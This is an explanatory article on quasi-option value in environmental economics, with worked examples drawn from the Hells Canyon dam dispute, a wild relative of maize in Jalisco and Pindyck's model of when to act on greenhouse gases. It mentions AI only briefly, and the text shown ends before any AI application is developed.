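# Quasi-option value and acting early when AI harm may be irreversible

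## What quasi-option value is and how to compute it

Quasi-option value is the gain in expected value from keeping a choice open, given that information will arrive before the choice must be made. It is a concept from environmental economics and cost-benefit analysis, the practice of adding up a project's gains and losses in money before deciding on it. Economists developed it for decisions about wild land, such as whether to dam a river, clear an old forest or mine a valley when nobody knows what the place would be worth in its natural state thirty years later. Damming a river is irreversible, but waiting a few years keeps both options open while biologists, engineers and visitors may learn more about what the dam would destroy and what its electricity would sell for. Comparing the average return on the dam with the average return on the wild river leaves out the value of being able to use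 what they learn, and quasi-option value corrects for this. The same reasoning applies to other decisions in which one action rules out the rest, including some about artificial intelligence (AI). For example, a company that publishes the trained parameters of an AI model cannot recall the copies.

The idea dates from 1974. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, took up the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution treated probabilistic damage as certain. They showed that in some important cases uncertainty about environmental costs lowers the net benefits of an activity, so an efficient policy will generally restrict it. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed the same idea independently. In a second article that year, Henry also defined the irreversibility effect, the claim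 that the prospect of learning more should make a decision-maker choose more flexibility today.

### The two-period model

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the problem to two periods, present and future. A planner holds a tract of wild land and chooses in each period whether to develop it. The variable d₁ equals 1 if the planner develops the land now and 0 if the planner preserves it, and d₂ records the same choice in the second period. Development is permanent, so a planner who develops now has no choice to make in the second period.

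B₁(d₁) is the benefit in the first period, net of environmental costs. B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ) is the present value of the benefit in the second period. It depends on whether the land is developed by then and on θ, a random quantity such as the future price of electricity or the medical usefulness of a plant that grows only on the tract. The planner learns θ only at the start of the second period, just before she chooses d₂.

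The model makes three further assumptions, which Fisher and Hanemann (1989) state in *Option Value*. The planner knows the first-period benefits for certain. Benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop all of the land or none of it. Most important, what she learns about θ does not depend on whether she has developed the land. Fisher and Hanemann defend this last assumption with the example of a wild species, whose value people discover by researching its properties, not by clearing its habitat. Economists call this independent learning, or learning by waiting. If only development can produce the information (learning by doing), the case for some early development is stronger.

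Consider first a planner who expects to learn. If she preserves the land now, the value of her position over both periods is

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

E stands for expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The planner first picks the better of preserving and developing for each possible θ, and only then averages the results over all values of θ.

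Now take a planner who ignores the prospect of learning. She replaces the uncertain future benefits with their averages and picks whichever average is higher:

V∗(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

Fisher concedes that this procedure may look irrational and adds that generations of cost-benefit analysts have followed it, himself among them.

If the planner develops at once, it makes no difference whether she expects to learn, because she can do nothing with the news:

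V̂(1) = V∗(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

Quasi-option value is the difference between the two valuations of preserving. The term B₁(0) appears in both and cancels, which leaves

V̂(0) − V∗(0) = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

Quasi-option value is the average payoff from making the best choice after news arrives, minus the highest average payoff from choosing without the news. It is never negative, because a planner who receives news can always disregard it and do what she would have done without it. If some possible news would change her choice, she gains whenever it arrives. The formal proof uses Jensen's inequality, a theorem that the average value of a convex function (one whose graph never bends downwards) is at least as large as the function's value at the average. Taking the larger of two numbers is a convex function, so the result follows.

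### A worked example

Suppose that developing the tract earns $10 million immediately. In the second period, it either earns another $100 million, with probability 0.6, or loses $80 million, with probability 0.4. Preserving it earns nothing in either period. A planner who waits and develops in the second period gets the same second-period result and gives up only the immediate $10 million.

Developing now is worth 10 + 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 38. A planner who ignores future information values waiting at 28, because in the second period developing returns 60 − 32 = 28 on average and preserving returns 0. By this calculation she should develop today, which is worth 10 more than waiting.

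Suppose instead that she takes account of what she will learn. She will develop and earn 100 if the news is good, and leave the land alone and earn 0 if it is bad. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, so the right decision is to wait. The quasi-option value is 60 − 28 = 32. This equals the 0.4 chance of bad news multiplied by the loss of 80 that she avoids by learning this before she develops.

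If the immediate gain rises from 10 to 40 and everything else stays the same, developing now is worth 68. The quasi-option value is still 32, but waiting is still worth only 60, so the planner should develop today, even though there is still a 40 per cent chance that she will regret it.

| | Immediate gain of 10 | Immediate gain of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 38 | 68 |
| Wait, ignoring future information | 28 | 28 |
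| Wait, using future information | 60 | 60 |
| Quasi-option value | 32 | 32 |
| Better choice | Wait | Develop now |

Waiting means giving up the first-period return, so the planner should wait as long as that return is smaller than the quasi-option value. This rule is valid when development looks better on average in the second period, as it does here. In this example, she should develop immediately once the first-period return exceeds 32.

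According to *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013), the planner should develop now only if the project's net present value, meaning its total expected return against doing nothing, exceeds the quasi-option value plus what Traeger calls the simple option value. The simple option value is the worth of being able to carry out the project later even if no new information arrives. In the example, the quasi-option value is 32 and the simple option value is 28, so the net present value must exceed 60. A project worth 38, as in the first version of the example, fails this test, and a project worth 68 passes. Comparing net present value with the quasi-option value alone would wrongly favor developing the first project, because 38 exceeds 32.

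Economists have disagreed about whether a quasi-option value of 32 makes sense in a case where waiting is a mistake. Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative (in the second version of the example it is 60 − 68 = −8). They describe quasi-option value as a shadow tax on development, a notional charge that leads a planner who ignores future information to the right decision. With the tax, she compares 28 for waiting with 38 − 32 = 6 for developing, and waits. In the second version, where the immediate gain is 40, she compares 28 with 68 − 32 = 36, and develops. Arrow and Fisher had already pointed out that an irreversible action may be the right one. On their account, irreversibility reduces the action's benefits, and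 the planner weighs the reduced benefits against the costs as usual.

The size of the tax depends on p, the probability of the good outcome. Developing has an average second-period return of 100p − 80(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 4/9. Above that point, the quasi-option value is 80(1 − p), the expected loss the planner avoids by preserving the land after bad news. Below it, a planner without information would preserve the land, so the quasi-option value is 100p, the expected gain from developing after good news. The quasi-option value peaks at about 44, when the two options look equally good on average, and falls to 4 at p = 0.95 and 10 at p = 0.1. A planner who is already nearly sure has little to gain from waiting, unless the unlikely gain or loss is much larger than in this example.

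### The three conditions

Quasi-option value arises only when uncertainty, irreversibility, and the opportunity to learn by waiting are all present, according to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's handbook on cost-benefit analysis. Removing one condition at a time from the example shows what each contributes.

Quasi-option value is 0 when there is no uncertainty, because the planner has nothing to learn. If she knew that development would earn 100, she would value waiting at 100 with or without further news.

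Waiting is better in this example only if development is costly enough to undo. If the planner could restore the valley at no cost, she would develop at once, collect the 10, and undo the development if the news was bad. This is worth 10 + 60 = 70, more than the 60 from waiting. The information is as valuable as before, but she can use it whether or not she develops first, so it gives her no reason to wait. In practice, most cases lie between free restoration and no possibility of restoration. If restoration costs c, developing now is worth 70 − 0.4c, so waiting is better once c exceeds 25, even though the valley can be restored.

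Similarly, the OECD chapter observes that a secondary forest may grow back where farmers cleared a primary one, and may look much the same, but its ecology will differ. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, sort losses by whether people can reverse them and whether people can make up for them in some other way. They place the wholesale loss of species among losses that are impossible to reverse and difficult to ameliorate.

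The information must also arrive before the second-period decision. If the planner learns the value of θ only afterward, waiting is worth 28 again. She must also think that some possible news would change her decision. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, shows in a more general model that quasi-option value is zero when every possible message leads to the same decision. If the loss of 80 in the example were instead a gain of 5, the planner would develop in the second period whatever she heard. Both terms of the formula would then equal 62, and the quasi-option value would be zero. Under this theory, a delay has no quasi-option value if no one studies the question in the meantime or if no finding would change the decision.

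### No need for risk aversion

The planner in the calculation above cared only about the average benefit, and she waited because waiting raised it from 38 to 60. Her choice did not depend on risk aversion, which is a willingness to accept a smaller guaranteed sum over a gamble with a higher average. Analysts who want to include risk aversion can measure the benefits in units of satisfaction instead of money, and the formula stays the same.

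An older concept in the same field has almost the same name. Burton Weisbrod introduced "option value" in 1964, and Charles Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman developed it in 1971. It concerns what people will pay to guarantee access to something when they are unsure whether they will want it or be able to get it. Suppose a visit to a national park next year has an expected benefit of $10 to someone, and she would pay $11 today to be sure of access. The extra dollar is option value in Weisbrod's sense. It comes from her attitude to risk, since no one learns anything before making a decision.

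The two quantities can also differ in sign. Cicchetti and Freeman concluded that option value is never negative, while Richard Schmalensee concluded in 1972 that it could be positive or negative. Anderson (1980) tried to reconcile these conclusions in *A note on option value and the expected value of consumer's surplus*. According to Fisher, economists now generally agree with Schmalensee. Arrow and Fisher added the prefix "quasi" to distinguish their concept from option value, although many later writers, including Fisher, drop it.

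### A value of information, on one condition

Most economists in the field now follow *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989), which interprets quasi-option value as the value of information to a planner who has refrained from developing in the first period. The ordinary value of information instead assumes that the planner is free to make the best first-period choice with or without the information.

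Quasi-option value differs from the ordinary value of information in both versions of the example. When the immediate gain is 10, a planner who expects no news will develop and obtain 38, while one who expects news will wait and obtain 60. The ordinary value of information is therefore 22, but the quasi-option value is 32. When the immediate gain is 40, the planner develops whether or not she expects news, so the news is worth nothing to her. The quasi-option value is still 32 because it measures what the news would be worth if she waited. Fisher and Hanemann proved in their 1989 paper that quasi-option value is never smaller than the ordinary value of information.

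Some published definitions confuse quasi-option value with the net gain from waiting. The formula in the OECD chapter subtracts the value of the better immediate commitment from the value of waiting, which gives 60 − 38 = 22 in the first version of the example. That 22 is the net gain from waiting, and it is close to what analysts of business investment compute when they value a real option, the right to make a costly and hard-to-undo investment now or later. But it is not the shadow tax that Arrow and Fisher defined, so when a policy document gives an estimate of "option value", it helps to check which subtraction was used.

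Quasi-option value is the benefit of a better way of deciding, according to a textbook by Freeman and colleagues that the OECD chapter quotes. The chapter is firm that it is not an additional benefit of the wild land, to be counted alongside fishing and scenery. Only analysts who would otherwise have used 28 need to add the 32, because anyone who compared 60 with 38 from the start already has the answer.

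The simple link between future information and present restraint depends on the choice being all-or-nothing. Hanemann found that some of his conclusions need modification once a planner can develop any fraction of the land. In Graham-Tomasi's general model, the irreversibility effect can fail because staying flexible means forgoing some returns, and the planner may not gain enough from using new information to make up for them. But he proves that the effect holds for a broad class of problems in which people extract a resource, such as timber or oil, with diminishing returns. A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, reports that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, though not where people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. The claim that people should commit to less when they expect to learn more is therefore safer to treat as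 a strong presumption than as a theorem.

The model also assumes that development is the irreversible act and that preservation keeps the choice open. A real planner has to establish which action is irreversible before computing a quasi-option value. The algebra would be the same with the labels exchanged, so if d₁ = 1 stands for building a pollution-control plant that the owner can never resell, quasi-option value counts in favour of delaying the plant. The OECD chapter gives global warming as a case where both courses have permanent consequences, since governments cannot recover what they spend on control (a sunk cost) and cannot reverse the warming that occurs while they wait.

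## The Hells Canyon dams

The first detailed study to put irreversibility into a cost-benefit calculation concerned a proposed dam on the Snake River in Hells Canyon, between Oregon and Idaho. The canyon is the deepest gorge in North America, and its narrow floor, steep walls and strong flow make it an excellent place to generate electricity. Banzhaf (2016), in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, describes an earlier contest there between the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which wanted one massive dam, and the Idaho Power company, which wanted three smaller ones. Idaho Power won and finished its third dam in 1967. The economists John Krutilla and Otto Eckstein had compared the two plans in a 1958 book, which treated the appeal of the wild canyon as outside economics.

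By then, a second contest was beginning downstream. Pacific Northwest Power, a joint venture of four private utilities, applied to build a dam at High Mountain Sheep, a mile above where the Salmon River joins the Snake. Washington Public Power Supply System filed a rival application, and the river had room for only one of the projects. The Federal Power Commission, which licensed such dams, would decide.

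The main loss would have been fish. Salmon and steelhead trout hatch in these rivers, swim to the Pacific and return to spawn. Eight federal dams already stood between High Mountain Sheep and the ocean. The majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Udall v. FPC* (1967) sets out what people knew about the danger. A reservoir slows the current that carries young fish to the sea and guides adults back. In August its deep water would hold less than three parts per million of oxygen, but salmon need about five. Many young fish die in the turbines. In federal studies of fish passage, between 10 and 55 per cent of young fish got out of a reservoir, depending on the year. The Commission expected real damage to the runs, but in 1964 it upheld the award of the license to Pacific Northwest Power.

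The Department of the Interior had asked the Commission in November 1960 to put off the decision. Its biologists were still studying whether fish could get past such high dams, and it expected power from a treaty with Canada to cover the region's needs in the meantime. This was a case for learning by waiting, because the studies would provide information and delay would do little harm. But the Department was not only defending the river, since in 1962 it urged the Commission to recommend that Congress consider a federal dam at the same site.

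The Court ruled 6–2 against the Commission. The Commission had assumed that someone must build the dam now, and had never found that delay would harm the public interest. The Court told it to consider whether anyone should build there at all. Neither the federal government nor Washington Public Power won the right to build (Bailey 2017). When the Commission took up the case again, Krutilla, who worked at the research institute Resources for the Future, appeared as an expert.

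### Why a dam and a canyon are not symmetric choices

Krutilla had changed his approach since 1958. In a 1967 article, "Conservation Reconsidered", he argued that the loss of a unique landscape is an economic cost to the people who care that it exists. He also pointed out that only the decision to develop it is irreversible.

Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon*, add that a dam's electricity has substitutes but the canyon does not. A household gets the same use from a kilowatt-hour whether it comes from falling water, coal or uranium, so each improvement in other kinds of power plant reduces what a dam is worth. Nobody can produce a second Hells Canyon, so if more people want to visit, the value of each visit rises. Krutilla and Cicchetti call such places irreplaceable assets.

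This difference changes the effect of discounting. Cost-benefit analysts discount future benefits, counting a dollar next year as worth less than a dollar today. Annual growth in a benefit offsets part of that discount, while annual shrinkage adds to it. Comparing the two benefits in the first year alone therefore favors the dam.

Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, express the argument as a mathematical model. A planner decides how much land to develop at each moment, and the developed area can never shrink. They show that she should forgo some development that is worthwhile now if she would soon want to undo it. When the benefits of development fall steadily relative to those of preservation, the best plan is to develop at the outset or never. They conclude that the planner should build the Hells Canyon project "immediately, if at all".

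### The value of the power

The benefit of a hydroelectric dam is the money it saves compared with the cheapest alternative source of the same power, which here was a thermal plant (one that makes electricity from heat, using a fuel such as coal or uranium). Conventional studies calculated this saving at the date of construction and assumed it would stay the same for the life of the dam. But the cost of thermal power had been falling by about 4.5 per cent a year for two decades.

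Krutilla and his colleagues assumed that thermal technology would keep improving by 3 to 5 per cent a year. In their model, utilities replace each thermal plant with a better one after thirty years. Newer plants also take over its work before then, so a plant that runs 90 per cent of the time when new runs about 30 per cent of the time in its twentieth year. Ignoring these improvements overstates the dam's gross benefits by only 5 to 11 per cent, but correcting for them cut its net value roughly in half because thermal power was already almost as cheap as the dam's. At a discount rate of 9 per cent and technical progress of 4 per cent a year, the dam had a net present value of $13.8 million.

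### The value of the canyon

Visitors to the canyon paid no market price, so Fisher and colleagues calculated how large the benefit from the wild canyon would have to be in the first year to match the dam over the whole period. This threshold depends on how fast the benefit grows. They assumed the number of visits people wanted to make would grow by 10 per cent a year for twenty years, until the canyon held as many visitors as it could without crowding. Growth in demand would then slow to the rate of population growth by the fiftieth year. Because incomes were rising, they also assumed the price people would pay for a given number of visits would rise by 5 per cent a year.

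On these assumptions, each dollar of first-year benefit has a present value of $172.35. Dividing $13.8 million by $172.35 gives a threshold of about $80,000. The table shows how the threshold changes with the discount rate and the growth in price.

| Discount rate | Net present value of the dam | Threshold if price grows 4% a year | Threshold if price grows 5% a year | Threshold if price grows 6% a year |
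|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $18.5 million | $109,149 | $70,363 | $39,674 |
| 9% | $13.8 million | $115,008 | $80,122 | $51,700 |
| 10% | $9.9 million | $110,240 | $80,888 | $56,397 |

The discount rate matters less than one might expect, because a higher rate lowers the present value of both building the dam and preserving the canyon.

Krutilla and Cicchetti then estimated the actual first-year benefit. State game agencies in Oregon and Idaho had counted visitors in 1969 with help from the U.S. Forest Service, and the economists projected those counts forward to 1976.

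| Use of the canyon | Visitor days, 1976 | Value per day | Annual benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing and other riverside recreation | 84,000 | $5 | $420,000 |
| Big game hunting | 7,000 | $25 | $175,000 |
| Bird hunting | 1,000 | $10 | $10,000 |
| Loss of quality in the remaining hunting | 29,000 | $10 | $290,000 |
| Total | | | $895,000 |

The total is about eleven times the threshold. A conventional study would have favored the dam, because its average annual benefit of $2.9 million is about three times the $895,000.

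### How much depends on the growth rates

The obvious objection is that the assumed growth rates determine the result. Together, the two rates make the canyon's annual benefit grow by about 15 per cent a year for twenty years, to some eighteen times its initial level. Because this growth is faster than the discount rate, each of those years adds more to the present value than the year before, but few trends in demand last twenty years.

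If the annual benefits of preservation did not grow, the dam would be worth more than the preserved canyon. A constant dollar a year is worth only $11.11 at a discount rate of 9 per cent, so the threshold would be about $1.24 million, well above $895,000. The improvement in thermal power matters much less. If the economists had ignored it, the dam's net value and the threshold would both have roughly doubled, but preservation would still have been worth far more than the dam.

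However, the canyon's benefit would match the dam's with far less growth than the study assumed. Growth of 2.4 per cent a year, continued indefinitely, would be enough. If the benefit grew by 10 per cent a year for twenty years and then stopped growing, with no rise in the price people would pay, the threshold would be about $390,000, less than half of the estimated benefit. A critic would therefore have to argue that demand for wild rivers would hardly grow, even though it was growing quickly at the time.

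The economists ran similar checks. Raising the growth in price from 4 to 5 per cent changed the threshold by 39 to 49 per cent, more than an equal proportional change in any other assumption did. Their highest threshold was $147,422, about a sixth of the estimated benefit. They also checked whether the price at the end of the period was believable, and found it comparable to a fee of about $10 at the income levels of the time. Still, Krutilla and Cicchetti acknowledge that the assumed values could decide the outcome in a closer case, and they list the growth in price among the first things to study further.

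The estimate of $895,000 is also open to question. The economists assigned a value to each day rather than studying demand for each activity, though they considered that value conservative given what people paid for private fishing and hunting rights. They also assumed that visitors had nowhere comparable to go. But they left out several losses, including damage to fish populations outside the immediate area. Even half the estimate would be more than five times the central threshold.

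### Values that drift apart and the value of learning

The Hells Canyon calculation contains no quasi-option value, though writers often cite it as an example. It depends on a forecast that the dam would become less valuable and the canyon more valuable. The planner makes this forecast at the start and never learns anything new. If she knew the future perfectly, her quasi-option value would be zero, and the case against the dam would be just as strong.

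In Arrow and Fisher's 1974 theory, the planner waits in order to learn, so the values of preservation and development do not need to drift apart. Anthony Fisher worked on both that paper and the 1972 study, which lists the later paper as forthcoming and says only that uncertainty might justify a further adjustment in favor of preservation. Krutilla and Cicchetti list the option value of the canyon's rare geology and ecology among the losses they did not estimate. They did not need an estimate because their comparison already favored preservation without one.

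The two arguments can also imply different timing. If values are drifting apart as forecast, the planner should build the dam now or never, but if she expects to learn more, she may do best to wait and then build. The Department of the Interior made the second kind of argument when it asked for time to study fish passage.

The value of learning would have mattered only if the two options had been closer in value. On the central assumptions, the canyon was worth about $154 million (the $895,000 multiplied by 172.35) and the dam $13.8 million, so the planner had no reason to build, whatever she expected to learn. With no growth in the canyon's benefit, the dam would have been worth about $3.9 million more than the canyon, and the planner would have had to ask whether the chance to decide after the fish studies was worth more than that difference.

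Fisher and colleagues noted that a planner who decides against the dam can change her mind if, for example, energy costs stop falling. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, which weakened the forecast of ever cheaper thermal power. The canyon was still intact, so the country could still choose to dam it or preserve it. Congress chose preservation in the Hells Canyon National Recreation Area Act, which President Gerald Ford signed on December 31, 1975. The Act protected the river and barred the Commission from licensing dams within the area. A later Congress could repeal the Act and allow a dam.

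## Rare plants, offshore oil and where information comes from

When the Department of the Interior asked for time to find out whether salmon could get past high dams, its biologists could measure fish passage at existing reservoirs, without the High Mountain Sheep dam being built. If building that dam had been the only way to learn what it would do to the salmon, delay would have taught the planner nothing, and its quasi-option value would have been zero.

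Fisher and Hanemann illustrate this condition with two cases in their 1985 reply to Freeman. Researchers can test a forest plant for medical uses while the forest stays as it is, which is learning by waiting. An oil company that wants to know whether a rock structure off the California coast holds enough oil to sell will probably have to drill exploratory wells. This is learning by doing, because drilling is the first stage of development.

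Fisher and Hanemann concede that their model, in which information simply arrives with time, is unrealistic, since someone has to pay for the research. The planner should not buy research that costs more than the information is worth. In the first version of the worked example, she should pay at most 22, the net gain from waiting, but she can pay for the research without clearing any land.

### The objection of Freeman, and of Miller and Lad

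Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, criticized Arrow and Fisher by claiming that quasi-option value can be negative, but he was confusing it with the net benefit of preservation. His second criticism was correct. If the planner can learn about the consequences of development only by developing some of the land, preserving all of it yields no information, and the prospect of learning becomes a reason to start developing. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, made the same point independently. Graham-Tomasi illustrates it with oil exploration in a wilderness, and accepts that it undermines the standard results on quasi-option value, including those he had just derived.

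Fisher and Hanemann agreed that learning by doing strengthens the case for some development. They argued that how much this matters in practice depends on whether development is the only source of the information and on how much development it takes to get it.

Fisher and Hanemann's answer to the first question depends on what the planner is uncertain about. Drilling resolves uncertainty about the benefits of development, such as the amount of oil. But their impression, which they did not support with a count of cases, was that most decisions to which economists had applied quasi-option value mainly involved uncertainty about the environmental costs of development or the benefits of preservation. Scientists usually resolve that kind of uncertainty by research. A plan to develop a tract may prompt the research, but the information comes from the research.

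The same project can involve both kinds of learning. An oil company may have to drill to find out how much oil there is, while biologists can study the coastal wildlife before anyone drills. In *Mining and Quasi-Option Value*, Costello and Kolstad (2015) analyze a mine whose environmental costs become clearer over time. They find that any uncertainty about these costs makes it best for society to delay mining until better information arrives, even if the expected environmental costs are the same as those of other mines. A planner therefore has to ask which unknown fact would change her decision and how she could discover it. These questions also matter in models of learning from AI deployment.

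Research can sometimes answer only part of the question. Fish passage through reservoirs varied widely from year to year, so measurements at existing dams could narrow the uncertainty about High Mountain Sheep but not remove it. The planner could have learned the rest only by building the dam, and by then it would have been too late to use the information.

Development can also destroy the source of the information. Graham-Tomasi observes that in many circumstances people learn more when they conserve more, which strengthens the case for restraint. Plant breeders, for example, need variety within a species, and that variety depends on the size of the wild population. Fisher (1987), in *Aspects of Species Extinction*, reports that wheat in the American Northwest loses its resistance to rust, a fungal disease, within about five years, and breeders then have to develop new strains using wild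 varieties. A seed bank with a few specimens would preserve the species but not all of this variety.

### How much a small trial can teach

Fisher and Hanemann call the relationship between how much the planner develops and how much she learns the "information production function." Freeman had assumed an extreme version, in which the planner learns nothing unless she develops, and any amount of development gives her all the information. In that case, she should develop the smallest possible amount, because she would learn as much from developing one acre as from developing the whole tract.

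The worked example shows what happens under less extreme assumptions. Suppose the planner can develop a share s of the tract now, which earns 10s immediately, and that this has a probability q(s) of revealing whether development is good or bad. If she gets the news, she develops the rest when it is good and stops when it is bad, but she cannot escape the loss on the land she has already developed. Her average second-period return is then 60 − 32s. If she gets no news, she develops everything and earns 28 on average. The total value of developing a share s is

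28 + 10s + 32 × q(s) × (1 − s)

The last term is the value of the information. It equals 32, the quasi-option value from the original example, multiplied by the chance of getting the news and by the share of the land on which she can still use it. Developing more land raises the chance of getting the news but lowers the share of the land on which she can use it.

| What early development reveals | Best share to develop now | Value |
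|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the whole tract is developed | 100% | 38 |
| The chance of news equals the share developed | About 66% | 41.8 |
| Developing 5% gives a 90% chance of news, and developing more adds nothing | 5% | 55.9 |
| Developing 5% is certain to give the news | 5% | 58.9 |

The best choice in the last two rows is a small trial, which is worth far more than developing everything at once (38) or leaving the whole tract alone for now and learning nothing (28). In the second row, the best first step is much larger and is worth only slightly more than full development. Fisher and Hanemann conclude that the right policy depends on how quickly further development stops adding information.

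Full development is better than a small trial once the immediate gain from developing the whole tract exceeds 32, the same threshold as before. If that gain is 40 instead of 10, for example, full development is worth 68, while a 5 per cent trial that is certain to give the news is worth 60.4.

Ignoring what a trial would teach leads to too much development. With an immediate gain of 10, a planner who makes this mistake values the 5 per cent trial at 28.5 and full development at 38, and so develops the whole tract. Fisher describes this as a bias toward full development over small development, similar to the bias from ignoring what can be learned by waiting. In the 1987 version of their reply to Freeman, Fisher and Hanemann call the finding that quasi-option value is positive "surprisingly robust" to different assumptions about learning. Learning by doing can reverse the advice to leave the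 whole tract alone for now, but there is often still a good case against developing everything at once.

Fisher adds that a trial must be small enough not to rule out much of the future benefit, and must provide information about the rest of the tract without affecting that land. An exploratory oil well might fail the second condition, because a blowout could foul the whole coast. If the only choice is to develop the whole tract or none of it, Fisher considers learning by doing irrelevant. He compares arguing for it in that case to the Vietnam-era explanation that soldiers had to destroy a village to save it.

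Attanasi and Montesano later studied the value of trials directly in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*. They define a "testing value", which arises when the chance of receiving information depends on how much land is developed. They show that if information can also come from elsewhere, testing value may lead a risk-neutral planner to preserve more land now, because it often makes partial development the best choice.

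### An estimate for wild maize

In 1993 Graham-Tomasi noted that economists had made few attempts to measure quasi-option value. One exception was Fisher and Hanemann's estimate for a wild relative of maize. Researchers had found the plant in a deliberate search of the Sierra de Manantlán, a remote mountain range in the Mexican state of Jalisco. It is immune to several major maize viruses and is perennial, so unlike ordinary maize it doesn't need replanting every year. According to Fisher and Krutilla, the area was due for development. They calculated that a successful hybrid could save American farmers about $4 billion a year, the approximate cost of preparing and seeding 28 million hectares at $150 a hectare. They called the figure highly conjectural.

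In their 1989 paper, Fisher and Hanemann use simplified equations for American maize supply and demand, which imply a price of about $2 a bushel and annual output of about 6.5 billion bushels. In the most favorable case they consider, a better maize plant reduces the cost of each bushel by 72 cents, which benefits consumers and farmers by $6.82 billion a year. They assume a 25 per cent chance that preservation yields any benefit, and that if it does, every cost reduction up to 72 cents is equally likely. The average benefit of preservation is then $0.763 billion a year.

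They assume that the benefit of developing the tract lies between a loss of $0.78 billion and a gain of $7 billion, with every value in this range equally likely. This gives a 90 per cent chance of a gain and an average of $3.111 billion, about four times the average for preservation. If the planner waits and learns both values, she can choose the larger one, which averages $3.439 billion. The quasi-option value is the difference between these averages, $0.328 billion. She should therefore develop now only if the current benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion. A planner who ignored future information would develop if the current benefits of development were greater by any amount.

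Fisher and Hanemann describe the example as partly hypothetical and say that they are "cheating", because researchers had already found the plant. They suggest reading the estimate as one for 1976, the year before the discovery. They add that the tract still matters after the discovery, because breeders would have poorer prospects with a single specimen.

The 1989 paper reports results for only one set of assumptions, but repeating the calculation with others shows how much depends on them.

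| Assumptions | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|
| As published | $0.328 billion |
| 10% chance of a benefit from preservation | $0.15 billion |
| No chance of a benefit from preservation | $0.04 billion |
| Largest cost reduction of 36 cents | $0.11 billion |

A small quasi-option value remains even if the plant is certain to be worthless, because the planner may still learn that development would lose money. Halving the largest possible cost reduction removes about two-thirds of the quasi-option value, so the estimate depends heavily on the most optimistic outcomes. The most favorable case also requires American maize output to nearly double, which stretches the equations far beyond the market they describe.

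The weakest assumption is the value of development. Fisher and Hanemann set its maximum at $7 billion to match the order of magnitude of the maximum for preservation, not from evidence about Jalisco. A remote mountain tract seems unlikely to earn $3 billion a year. If the range were a tenth as large, development would be worth $0.31 billion on average, less than preservation, and even a planner who expected no new information would choose to preserve the land in the second period.

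### Why the estimate cannot be added to a total

Fisher and Hanemann also propose surveying the planner to get the figure. The survey would ask how much she would pay to learn about future benefits before her second decision, if she does not develop now. It could instead ask the least money she would accept to go without the information. The two answers could differ unless she regards extra income as a perfect substitute for information.

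Calculating or asking for a quasi-option value does not make it a separate benefit, however. Freeman had written that it is "not a magnitude which can be estimated separately" and that it is a product of a properly structured decision analysis, not an input to one, and Fisher and Hanemann agreed with him on this point in 1985. They contrast it with existence value, which is what people would pay simply to know that something survives, and which an analyst can add to the value of using a place. But in the maize example, she has to calculate the $3.439 billion, which already includes the value of learning, before she can find the $0.328 billion.

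## Greenhouse gases and the two kinds of irreversibility

In Hells Canyon and Jalisco, the planner could keep both choices open by leaving the land alone. Climate policy has no such option. While governments wait, greenhouse gases build up in the atmosphere. Narain and Fisher (1999), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, cite an estimate that 13 to 18 per cent of the carbon dioxide people emit will stay there for several thousand years, while the rest decays over centuries. But governments that act early commit money to cutting emissions (abatement), and a power company cannot turn its new equipment back into cash if warming proves harmless.

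The irreversibility effect can therefore favor either waiting or acting early. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) compares a policy's sunk cost, which nobody can recover if the policy proves unnecessary, with its sunk benefit, the irreversible damage that adopting it early prevents. Cost-benefit studies that ignore sunk costs favor adopting a policy too early, and studies that ignore sunk benefits favor adopting it too late. Either mistake can be the larger one, depending on the case.

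### A policy that costs $2 billion

Pindyck's example has two decision dates, today and ten years from now. Polluters emit 300,000 tons a year, and each ton does $20 of harm each year it remains in the environment. Two per cent of the accumulated pollutant disappears each year, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. The planner can end all emissions permanently for $2 billion, none of which she can recover. In year ten she will learn whether the annual harm per ton will be $10 or $30 from then on, and the two are equally likely.

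The benefit of ending emissions is E × θ / (r × (r + δ)), where E is annual emissions, θ is the annual harm per ton, r is the discount rate and δ is the share of the pollutant that decays each year. With θ at $20, the benefit is $2.5 billion. Subtracting the $2 billion cost leaves $0.5 billion, so a conventional study would recommend acting now.

If the planner waits and learns that the harm is $30, ending emissions from year ten is worth $3.75 billion, which is $1.75 billion more than it costs. If the harm is $10, ending emissions is worth only $1.25 billion, so she does nothing. The policy breaks even at a harm of $16. The average gain is $0.875 billion in year ten, which is worth $0.587 billion today. Waiting is better than acting now by $0.087 billion.

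The quasi-option value of waiting is the part of this that comes from learning. A planner who waited ten years and learned nothing would adopt the policy anyway, which would be worth $0.335 billion today. The quasi-option value is 0.587 − 0.335, or about $0.251 billion. It outweighs the $0.165 billion she loses by postponing a worthwhile policy, so here it favors delaying environmental protection.

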